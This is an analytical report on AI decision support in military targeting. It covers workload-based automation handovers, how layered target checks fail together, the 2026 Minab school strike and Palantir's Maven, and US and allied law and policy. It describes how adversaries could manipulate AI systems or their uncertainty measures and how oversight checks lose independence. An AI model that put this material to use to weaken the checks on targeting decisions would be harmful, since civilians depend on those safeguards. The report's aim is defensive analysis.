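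Later work supports sharing tasks with software more than it supports any particular trigger for handing them over. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified fewer targets correctly under fully manual control than when software acted with their consent or subject to their veto. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested software that had learned when to take over tasks, partly from physiological data. Participants rated their workload at 2.38 with this software and 2.71 with a different controller, but they rated it highest, at 2.99, with a variant of the learning software.

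In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed simulated cockpit tasks that software could take over. Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time improved their scores by about one point but did not make the work feel easier.

The aviators' stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. This is a problem for an equation that sets an agent's authority partly by trust, at least if a command measures trust with a questionnaire. Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a modest link, but observed behaviour seems a safer measure of trust than stated attitudes.

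Aviators were also more likely to accept the software's offers of help when their workload was high. That is sensible if the software is good at the task, but it also makes an overloaded officer's consent a weak check on an agent that requests more authority.

### Who should decide when a task changes hands?

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested transfer in both directions with 24 US Army aviators (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). Their software estimated workload from the tasks on the screen. In half of the sessions, the software acted on its own, moving a task to the automation when estimated workload rose above an upper threshold and giving one back to the aviator when workload fell below a lower threshold. In the other sessions, it only suggested these changes and the aviator decided.

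The researchers paused the simulation at random times and asked the aviators questions about it. On questions that tested understanding, aviators who controlled the transfers scored 0.85 out of 1 with a simple display and 0.82 with one that explained the automation. When the software forced the transfers, they scored 0.70 and 0.57, respectively. With forced transfers, they also spent more time watching the fuel-management task while the software was running it, which defeats much of the purpose of handing it over.

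Part of this advantage may come from the questions, one of which asked which tasks the software had automated in the previous round. People who had made those choices themselves were almost certain to do better on it. On questions about what was on the screen at that moment, scores were slightly higher in the forced sessions. But a person needs to know who is doing what after a transfer, so the result still supports asking for consent when there is time.

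There isn't always time to get a person's consent before software takes over a task. The collision-avoidance software on F-16s takes control without the pilot's consent because a pilot who has passed out can't give it. An armed force could require consent by default and list the emergencies in which software may take over without it.

The lower threshold reduces automation when workload drops. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues for this because people with too little to do lose attention and awareness. The two thresholds are meant to keep the person's workload within a band. The gap between them also prevents a task from changing hands every few seconds, as it could if workload hovered around a single limit.

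### Handing control back at the worst moment

An agent is most likely to hand control back to a person when a situation is too difficult for it, and by then the person may have little time to understand the problem. The clearest examples come from cars. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, too late for any driver to do much.

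The drivers were supposed to be watching all along, and many had time to react. In a later NHTSA analysis of 109 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 54% of them. Yet in 82% of 135 incidents, drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. An earlier handover might have saved some of these drivers, but others needed something to keep them paying attention.

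Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured the same problem in simulated air traffic control. Half of their 204 students had software that automatically resolved conflicts between aircraft. The other half had software that only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the decision to the student. Each kind of software missed six of the 30 conflicts.

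More automation improves routine work but leaves people less prepared when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. When software missed a conflict between aircraft, students using the more powerful version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than those using the weaker version, though both groups resolved about the same number. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the five-mile minimum separation.

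For every point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to fix a conflict that the software had missed. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no effect of workload, so this result is uncertain. If the effect is real, the safety loop of Maathuis and Cools would return decisions to people when they are most likely to miss something.

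The timing of a planned handover should therefore depend on how long a person needs to take over. Suppose that an agent is tracking 12 possible targets and an officer needs 15 seconds to understand each one, or three minutes in total. If the agent hands over control 90 seconds before a weapon must be released, the officer will be responsible for all 12 targets but have time to check only six. The agent should alert the officer earlier or first make more time, for instance by keeping the aircraft in a holding pattern. The F-16 software does something similar when it levels the jet before returning control.

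### Separate limits for separate tasks

Setting each kind of authority separately removes much of the difficulty. An overloaded officer may need the agent to do more routine work but have less power over the strike. The agent could keep sorting messages and watching the map for changes while losing permission to nominate targets. The single stock U can't represent this because it raises or lowers every kind of authority together.

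*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* sets fixed limits on what an agent may do in different kinds of work. In administration, an agent may search and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely. At the level of a theatre of operations, it may propose courses of action for a commander to approve. In tactical units, it may only issue alerts and suggestions, and people directly control anything that affects a weapon. Under this scheme, an agent can't gain control of a weapon by performing well or winning an officer's trust.

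Hepworth and colleagues would give machines more freedom to act if the commander sets the limits beforehand. Both approaches reduce handovers during a mission but adapt poorly to unforeseen events. A reasonable compromise is to fix the maximum authority for each task in advance and let actual authority vary below that limit. Authority over force should fall quickly after a serious error and rise only after a person has reviewed the evidence.

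An enemy could try to exploit how quickly the agent loses authority when uncertainty rises. If jamming or false radar contacts raise the measured uncertainty, the staff suddenly have more decisions to make, perhaps minutes before an attack. A command could limit the damage by letting the agent keep its routine tasks however high the uncertainty, and by keeping a second team ready to share the decisions that return to people.

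## Why do errors get past several layers of checks?

Several checks can fail together if they all depend on the same faulty record or have to meet the same impossible deadline. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The target had passed a long series of reviews, but most reviewers seem to have relied on the same outdated database entry.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

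Suppose that a command puts every proposed target through five checks, and that each check misses 20% of the errors that reach it. If the checks are independent, the share of errors that get past all five is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

That is 0.032%, or about three errors in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of the errors come from a source that every check relies on, such as a database that lists a school as a barracks. No check can catch these errors, because every check compares the target with the same wrong entry. Of 10,000 errors, all 1,000 of these get through, along with about three of the other 9,000. About 10% of errors now get through, more than 300 times as many as before.

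This is the arithmetic behind a common-cause failure. If a share *c* of the errors is invisible to every check, and each of *n* checks misses a share *m* of the rest, the share that gets through is:

c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

With *c* at 10%, a sixth check of the same kind would stop about two more errors in 10,000, while halving *c* to 5% would stop about 500. A command that can make only one of these improvements should correct the database.

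A shared deadline does similar damage but is harder to spot. Suppose each of five checks misses 20% of errors on a calm day and 60% on a rushed day. Together, they let through about 0.03% of errors on a calm day and 7.8% on a rushed day. If one day in ten is rushed, each check misses 24% of errors on average. A planner who multiplied these averages would expect about 0.08% of errors to get through. The true figure is about 0.8%, ten times higher, because all five checks get worse on the same day.

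### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends on journalists' interviews, mostly with anonymous officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters, in the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in the inquiry told them that many smaller decisions led to the strike and that there were several chances to prevent it.

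Counts of the dead in the Iranian school strike vary. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's September investigation reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An NPR story on Michigan Public's site (2026) puts the toll at at least 165 civilians. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175 dead, which Reuters could not confirm.

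Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government has not publicly accepted this. The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. According to Bloomberg, the school site was one of the targets recommended for the first day, and sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

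### A database entry years out of date

The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013 and, in 2016, a fence and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

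The Pentagon's targeting data still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The authoritative source for such data, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". These details come from another Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

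Under the Pentagon's revised doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is also the national database for target lists and no-strike lists. If it wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, that one mistake can put the school on the target list and presumably also keep it off the no-strike list. A planner who compares the two lists may still think they are separate safeguards.

Old targeting records were a well-known problem. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for low-priority places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. The armed forces therefore had good reason to expect outdated records in Iran, and knew roughly how long it would take to fix them.

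### An analyst noticed

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official targeting database, and the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. According to Bloomberg, The New York Times reported that an analyst had recognised the building as a likely school and told one other person.

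An analyst with access to images saw the error seven years before the strike, but apparently could not change the official record or suspend the target. At least two systems for recording remarks about imagery have historically not been linked to the targeting database, so the same thing could have happened at many other sites.

Bloomberg's sources also describe a step called target vetting, in which officials consider new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this step optional. One former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command, which ran the war, did vet targets beforehand, according to the June report in the Los Angeles Times. But officials can weigh a disagreement only if they know about it, and the analyst's remark was in the wrong system.

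### Commanders set aside the alerts

The Pentagon's target-development platform also had automatic alerts for users to re-verify old information. Senior commanders set these aside at the start of the war, according to a July CNN report summarised by Aydogan (2026) for the Anadolu news agency. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who gave "expediency" as the reason and thought the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

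These alerts were database warnings about the age of records. No AI agent had examined the site, found a school and objected. Such an alert can show that nobody has looked at a building for ten years, but not what the building is used for now.

That limitation may help explain why commanders ignored the alerts. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to CNN's sources. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to pick out the one that was a school. Checking them all would also have been slow. If the North Korean effort covered about 4,000 targets in a year, re-verifying 1,000 at the same pace would take three months.

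Commanders could still have struck only the targets with fresh records on the first day, or started by updating the old records in populated areas. Instead, according to Aydogan, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, for later. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but less sense for protecting civilians, since a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. Fixed sites are also the easiest to check in advance, because they will still be there when the new image arrives.

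### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before this war, they used Palantir's Maven Smart System to do much of that work in several minutes.

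Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that armed forces were using such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The pace also directly affected checking. Software had cut the time needed to prepare a list to minutes, but someone still had to obtain and study a new photograph of each building.

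A process that got 99.9% of its targets right would still have hit one wrong site that day, so the strike on the school alone can't show how error-prone the process was. The reports of a lost remark and ignored alerts are better evidence of serious faults in it, because they concern how staff handled information and not just one bad outcome.

### Reviewers who shared a wrong premise

US target reviews have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. At Minab, confidence that the site was military stayed high as the target moved through these stages, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings.

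Each reviewer could have done a competent job and still approved the strike. For example, an imagery specialist might confirm that a building stands at the coordinates. A lawyer might conclude that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target. A weapons officer might pick a missile that will destroy a two-storey building. All three judgments are reasonable if the record is right, but none of the reviewers checks whether it is.

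A commander who sees that several specialists have approved a target will feel more confident than if only one had. That confidence is justified if each specialist had separate evidence, but if they all relied on the same entry, five approvals provide little more evidence than one.

Comparing old and new satellite images of the school could have shown reviewers that their information was outdated. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers can compare images in detail for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested this for the school. Without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

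### The civilian-harm team

One group might have started instead by asking who used the building. The Pentagon built up civilian harm mitigation teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a mistaken identification. Before a strike, these teams map the civilian surroundings, estimate whether civilians are present and develop options with less risk.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this work. Staff across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, according to Bloomberg's September investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News cites ProPublica reporting that the command later refilled a few posts. The inspector general's May findings on staff losses are consistent with these reports.

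No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The cuts were only part of the reason. Officials had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations, so even a team of ten would not have saved the school.

Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the error. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 sites each. At 30 minutes per site, that is 50 hours of work per person, or about four 12-hour days, so the team could have finished in the final week only by looking briefly at each site. But even a brief search for schools near each target might have caught this error, since the school had a website and murals visible from space.

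### Was Maven at fault?

Accounts differ on Maven's role in the error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and that they saw it as a common human mistake in war. The former officials who spoke to Semafor also blamed people. But Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why.

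A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often expect things that are not in the contracts.

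These accounts can be reconciled. People made the wrong entry, and Maven may have processed it exactly as designed. But the staff may have relied on a check that did not exist, taking the absence of an alert from Maven as a sign that the data was sound. That would be a form of automation bias.

More errors can get through when reviewers believe in a check that doesn't exist. Suppose that three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, so that 0.8% get past all three. If the reviewers wrongly come to believe that software is checking the data too, they may become less careful and each miss 30%. Then 2.7% of errors get through, more than three times as many. Commands should therefore list what each system does not check and make sure that each system's users have read the list.

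Maven may have contributed to the mistake by making it practical to prepare so many targets in so little time, though the evidence doesn't support the claim that an AI chose to attack a school. Without Maven's speed, commanders would have had to attack fewer sites or start planning earlier, and either might have left more time for checking. They might also have rushed the work by hand and made the same mistake.

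### How Maven has changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The armed forces have added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

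These changes bring Maven closer to mutual oversight than anything the armed forces reportedly used in February. The software now re-examines intelligence that people have assembled and reviewed, and can flag what they missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot judge how good the new checks are without knowing how many false alarms they raise and how many errors they miss.

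The changes leave some of the old weaknesses in place. Maven can't remove a target by itself, so a commander in a hurry could dismiss its flags, as commanders did with the database alerts. It also can't correct the authoritative database. If Maven flags a building as a school and an analyst drops the target, another unit that takes its targets from the database may nominate the same building later unless someone updates the entry. The analyst's 2019 remark was lost in much the same way.

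Another problem is that the Maven platform now helps both to produce the target list and to review it. If it matches a building to the wrong coordinates, the review may repeat the mistake and find nothing wrong. A separate program with its own map would be a better check on that kind of error, even if it were less sophisticated.

### Learning from the strike

A review after a strike can protect people near the next target. The US armed forces normally assess a strike in three phases. Cohen reports that staff completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike. In the third phase, analysts, almost always at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. This phase had not begun by early July.

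A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third phase because the inquiry had to come from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA is responsible for MIDB and MARS and would have been reviewing the failure of its own databases. Cohen's other sources replied that both reviews could have happened at the same time.

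An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the independent inquiry, but the report went to Central Command in April and was still there in July. One source said the command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them. Commanders who were still launching strikes might have learned something useful from the interviews. Central Command has since changed its procedures, so some lessons clearly got through, but it is hard to tell which ones.

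People who deliver unwelcome findings also need protection. In 2025 President Trump claimed that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The DIA judged that they had not, and its director later lost his job. An analyst who has seen this happen may hesitate before reporting that the armed forces have hit a school. Several analysts with the same fear of punishment will tend to stay silent together, which can produce a common-cause failure even when each has separate data.

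### Two errors at sea

At Minab, software processed an old human error. During the same war, an analyst's use of AI led to an error about a Chinese ship's cargo, and US forces acted on it by preparing to board the ship.

An AI-generated error becomes much harder to spot once it is part of an analyst's report. A commander who reads a chatbot's answer knows that it may be invented. If the same answer arrives in an intelligence report in the standard format, the commander will probably assume that a person has checked it against a source, even though the format is no evidence of that.

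Repetition makes this worse. Suppose two other offices mention the ship's supposed cargo in their own summaries. A planner now has three documents that agree, but all three are based on one AI answer. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. The remedy is to trace every important claim to the person or sensor that first observed it, and to count claims with the same origin only once.

It is still unclear which check caught the error, but a boarding takes hours to prepare and carry out, which gave someone time to correct the report. A missile strike based on the same report might have been over before anyone asked where the claim had come from.

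In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy fighter for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's inquiry, published a year later, criticised the lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that crew members did not challenge a developing mistake firmly enough. Many people in a ship's combat centre could challenge a mistake, but they look at much the same radar picture and answer to one captain, so extra people help only if they notice something different and feel free to speak up.

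### What happened when Maven came to Somalia

The case of one school can't show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, covers a longer period of US operations in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. Engineers had trained Maven's early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

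The study found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of Maven, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Supporters of military AI often promise greater precision, but if Maven had made strikes much safer, one might expect some sign of it in the record.

The result does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of US strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes made with and without the software. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The man who led Maven's integration called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts, which suggests that strikes there may have differed from those elsewhere in other ways too.

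The number of strikes also affects how to read such a finding. Suppose that 20 strikes a year each have a 10% chance of harming civilians, an average of two harmful strikes. Software then halves the risk to 5%, but the armed forces find more targets and carry out 60 strikes, so the average rises to three. The campaign would have become more harmful even though the software made each strike safer. Both facts would matter, but a count of civilian deaths alone would show only the increase in harm.

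The Pentagon could settle much of this by matching its strike records to its logs of when staff used Maven. Outside researchers could compare Somalia with a country where US forces operated under similar rules without the software, if they can find one.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that shows how better detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the three men in the vehicle. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

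If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but finding a vehicle doesn't show who is inside. Software that helps people notice what they have missed can add targets as well as remove them. It works as a safeguard only if it is also designed to look for signs that a target is civilian, and people have time to respond to those signs.

### What makes a check independent

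An independent check needs its own data and its own time. To help stop a strike, it also needs the power to halt one or a reliable way to reach someone with that power. The table applies these conditions to the checks at Minab and to the revised version of Maven, as far as the published reports allow.

| Check | Own data | Own time | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Yes, satellite images | Yes, seven years before the strike | No, and the remark never reached commanders |
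| Database alerts | No, only the age of the record | No, commanders were rushing to start the war | No, commanders could set them aside |
| Later human reviewers | Apparently not, since they shared the wrong classification | Very little | Commanders could stop the strike, but lawyers could only advise |
| Civilian-harm team | Probably, if officials had consulted it | Unknown, as it did not take part | Probably only advisory |
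| Maven after the changes | Partly, through public sources | Yes, it can work before staff finish their review | No, it can only flag problems |

No check in the table clearly meets all three conditions. The analyst came close, and a direct link from the analyst's tool to the targeting database might have helped more than another stage of review.

An independent check needs data from a different origin, not just a separate database. If staff copy the MIDB entry into a second system every night, any error in the entry will appear in both. A fresh satellite image, a phone call to someone who knows the town, or the school's own website would provide separate evidence. The same applies to AI agents. A second copy of the agent that nominated a target will probably misread the same blurred image in the same way, so a command should check the nomination with a different model, different data, or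 preferably both.

Even a mediocre check can be worth adding if it is independent. In the example with 10,000 errors, about 1,000 got through because they came from a shared source. A sixth check that used fresh images and caught only half of these would reduce the number to about 500. If it used the shared source instead, it could miss all 1,000 even if it were otherwise flawless.

Reviewers must start early enough to finish their checks, and they must keep that time even when planners fall behind. Commanders could limit the target list to the number of sites that reviewers can examine by the deadline, or hold any unexamined target for a later day. This would have made the opening assault on Iran smaller, perhaps considerably, and a commander might reasonably fear giving Iran more time to strike back. Making that trade-off openly would be fairer than approving targets based on reviews that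 nobody had time to do.

The power to halt an attack can be limited. A rule might block attacks on any target whose record is more than two years old until someone has looked at a new image. A commander could override the rule, but only for one target at a time and with a written reason. The commander could then still attack a launcher that was about to fire, but could not dismiss hundreds of alerts at once to save time.

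Independent checks also have drawbacks. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy who knows that software consults them could add a false school beside a missile depot. Reviewers who work apart from the planners may lack facts the planners know, and so raise more mistaken objections. These problems are good reasons to have a person examine each flag, but they don't justify giving every reviewer the same source.

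Armed forces can measure how independent their checks are. In an exercise, organisers could plant 100 errors in target files, including some in the shared database. If two checks each miss 20 errors independently, about four errors should get past both. If 15 get past both, the checks have a common weakness, and organisers can look for it by studying those 15 errors.

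## What do military policy and international law require?

No treaty or published policy reviewed here requires software to check the people who plan an attack. The law of armed conflict requires those people to verify their targets but lets them choose the method. Most of the newer rules on AI concern weapons that pick their own targets. These rules would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because people had put it on the target list.

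### The law of armed conflict

The fullest treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The United States never joined it but accepts the basic duties:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
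- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A ship's crew with 28 seconds before a missile arrives can check very little, while a staff that has known about a fixed site for years can get a new photograph of it. The law therefore requires the most checking in deliberate targeting, where there is time for several layers of review.

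States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure for these reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

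In September 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer, but an AI agent that accumulates memory may change after the review ends. Under the same memo, the services can't repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, so someone must decide whether a software update is material. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, which gives a doubtful reviewer a reason to approve if approvals don't require one.

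### Why the duties fall on people and states

The protocol requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states are responsible for what their armed forces do. These rules rely on deterrents, such as the threat of a court martial, that have no effect on software. If the planner's duty to verify a target passed to software, no person would hold that duty.

When a machine selects the target, the law applies to the people who deployed it. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that this no longer works, because international law governs human decisions and does not cover much of what autonomous weapons do. His main example is a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants whom AI had identified. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of such attacks, "We just launch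 it and we know everything will be dead."

That remark also shows why the old rules still apply. Whoever chose the field knew what the drones would do there, so they had to make sure beforehand that it held no civilians. The argument is stronger for less predictable weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Civilian harm is hard to weigh when the place is unknown. If the weapon also has no radio link, like the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, nobody can cancel the attack after launch, so the people who send it have to do all their checking first.

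### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last publicly revised in January 2023, is the basis of US policy on autonomous weapons. Its central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not mean that a person must approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A captain who sets a ship's defences to shoot down any incoming missile for the next hour has exercised judgement. A commander who releases a drone to hunt vehicles all day could claim the same, though less convincingly, and the phrase provides no test for distinguishing the two cases.

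The directive also requires realistic tests, checks of hardware and software, and training for operators. When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense said that those who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on what the armed forces may develop. Engineers, testers, senior officials and operators can each catch a fault, although most of them do their work before the weapon reaches a unit.

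The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to the cyberattack that Maathuis and Cools simulated. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, presumably including most targeting software. Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates is at most semi-autonomous. The directive covers whether such a missile works as intended, but not whether the target file is ten years out of date.

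CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense for a program that nominates targets which people approve in seconds, but it would be excessive for a digital map. The Pentagon would need to draw a line between them, and it seems reasonable to base it on whether the software nominates targets.

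### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg account published by NDTV. Under the doctrine, commanders must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't include any.

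A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is compatible with the passage in joint doctrine about AI initiating actions if the official was describing current practice, since the passage is in a chapter on the future. Commanders are expected to follow joint doctrine, which is not law, but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

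If AI begins to initiate attacks, it will be less clear who "decides upon" them. An officer who watches a screen and doesn't object may not have decided anything. The safer reading is that the commander made the decision by switching the system on, and had to take the precautions then.

### The 90-day order

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. By early December there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so people outside the government cannot tell whether a new version exists or what it requires.

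The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. The definition covers human checks on AI but has no counterpart for AI checks on humans.

Under its accountability clause, commanders remain responsible only for "these obligations", which in context refers to the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. The law of war is covered only by a general requirement that AI systems comply with applicable laws.

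Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that involve targeting recommendations. He also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, to get an ally to withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. That risk is a good reason to test systems against deception before fielding them, and 90 days is not long to write rules for such testing.

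### The annual defence bill

Congress may settle some of these questions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement, which Liang notes has lacked a clear definition, and defines part of what the phrase requires. Under the bill, operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, and intervene or end its operation. The system must also have fail-safes that allow manual control and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

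The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that systems work against opponents who adapt. This requirement is hard to take seriously, because the Pentagon's own budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also have a central repository collect reports of failures and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they show which checks nearly failed before anyone is hurt.

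The Senate text would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The second provision matters for decision-support systems because it covers planning, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. It doesn't define appropriate judgement, so a 20-second glance might be enough to comply.

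Another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Outside testers would be a more independent check, because the command would help judge whether drones were ready while under pressure to field them quickly.

None of this is law yet. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, asking it to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If they don't pass one before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses.

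### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "appropriate human oversight" under Joint Service Publication 936, its 2024 policy on dependable AI. An earlier policy paper promised meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets these phrases beside the American and NATO ones. The difference in wording could matter, because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas oversight suggests that someone keeps watching. But "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" let the ministry decide how much oversight is enough.

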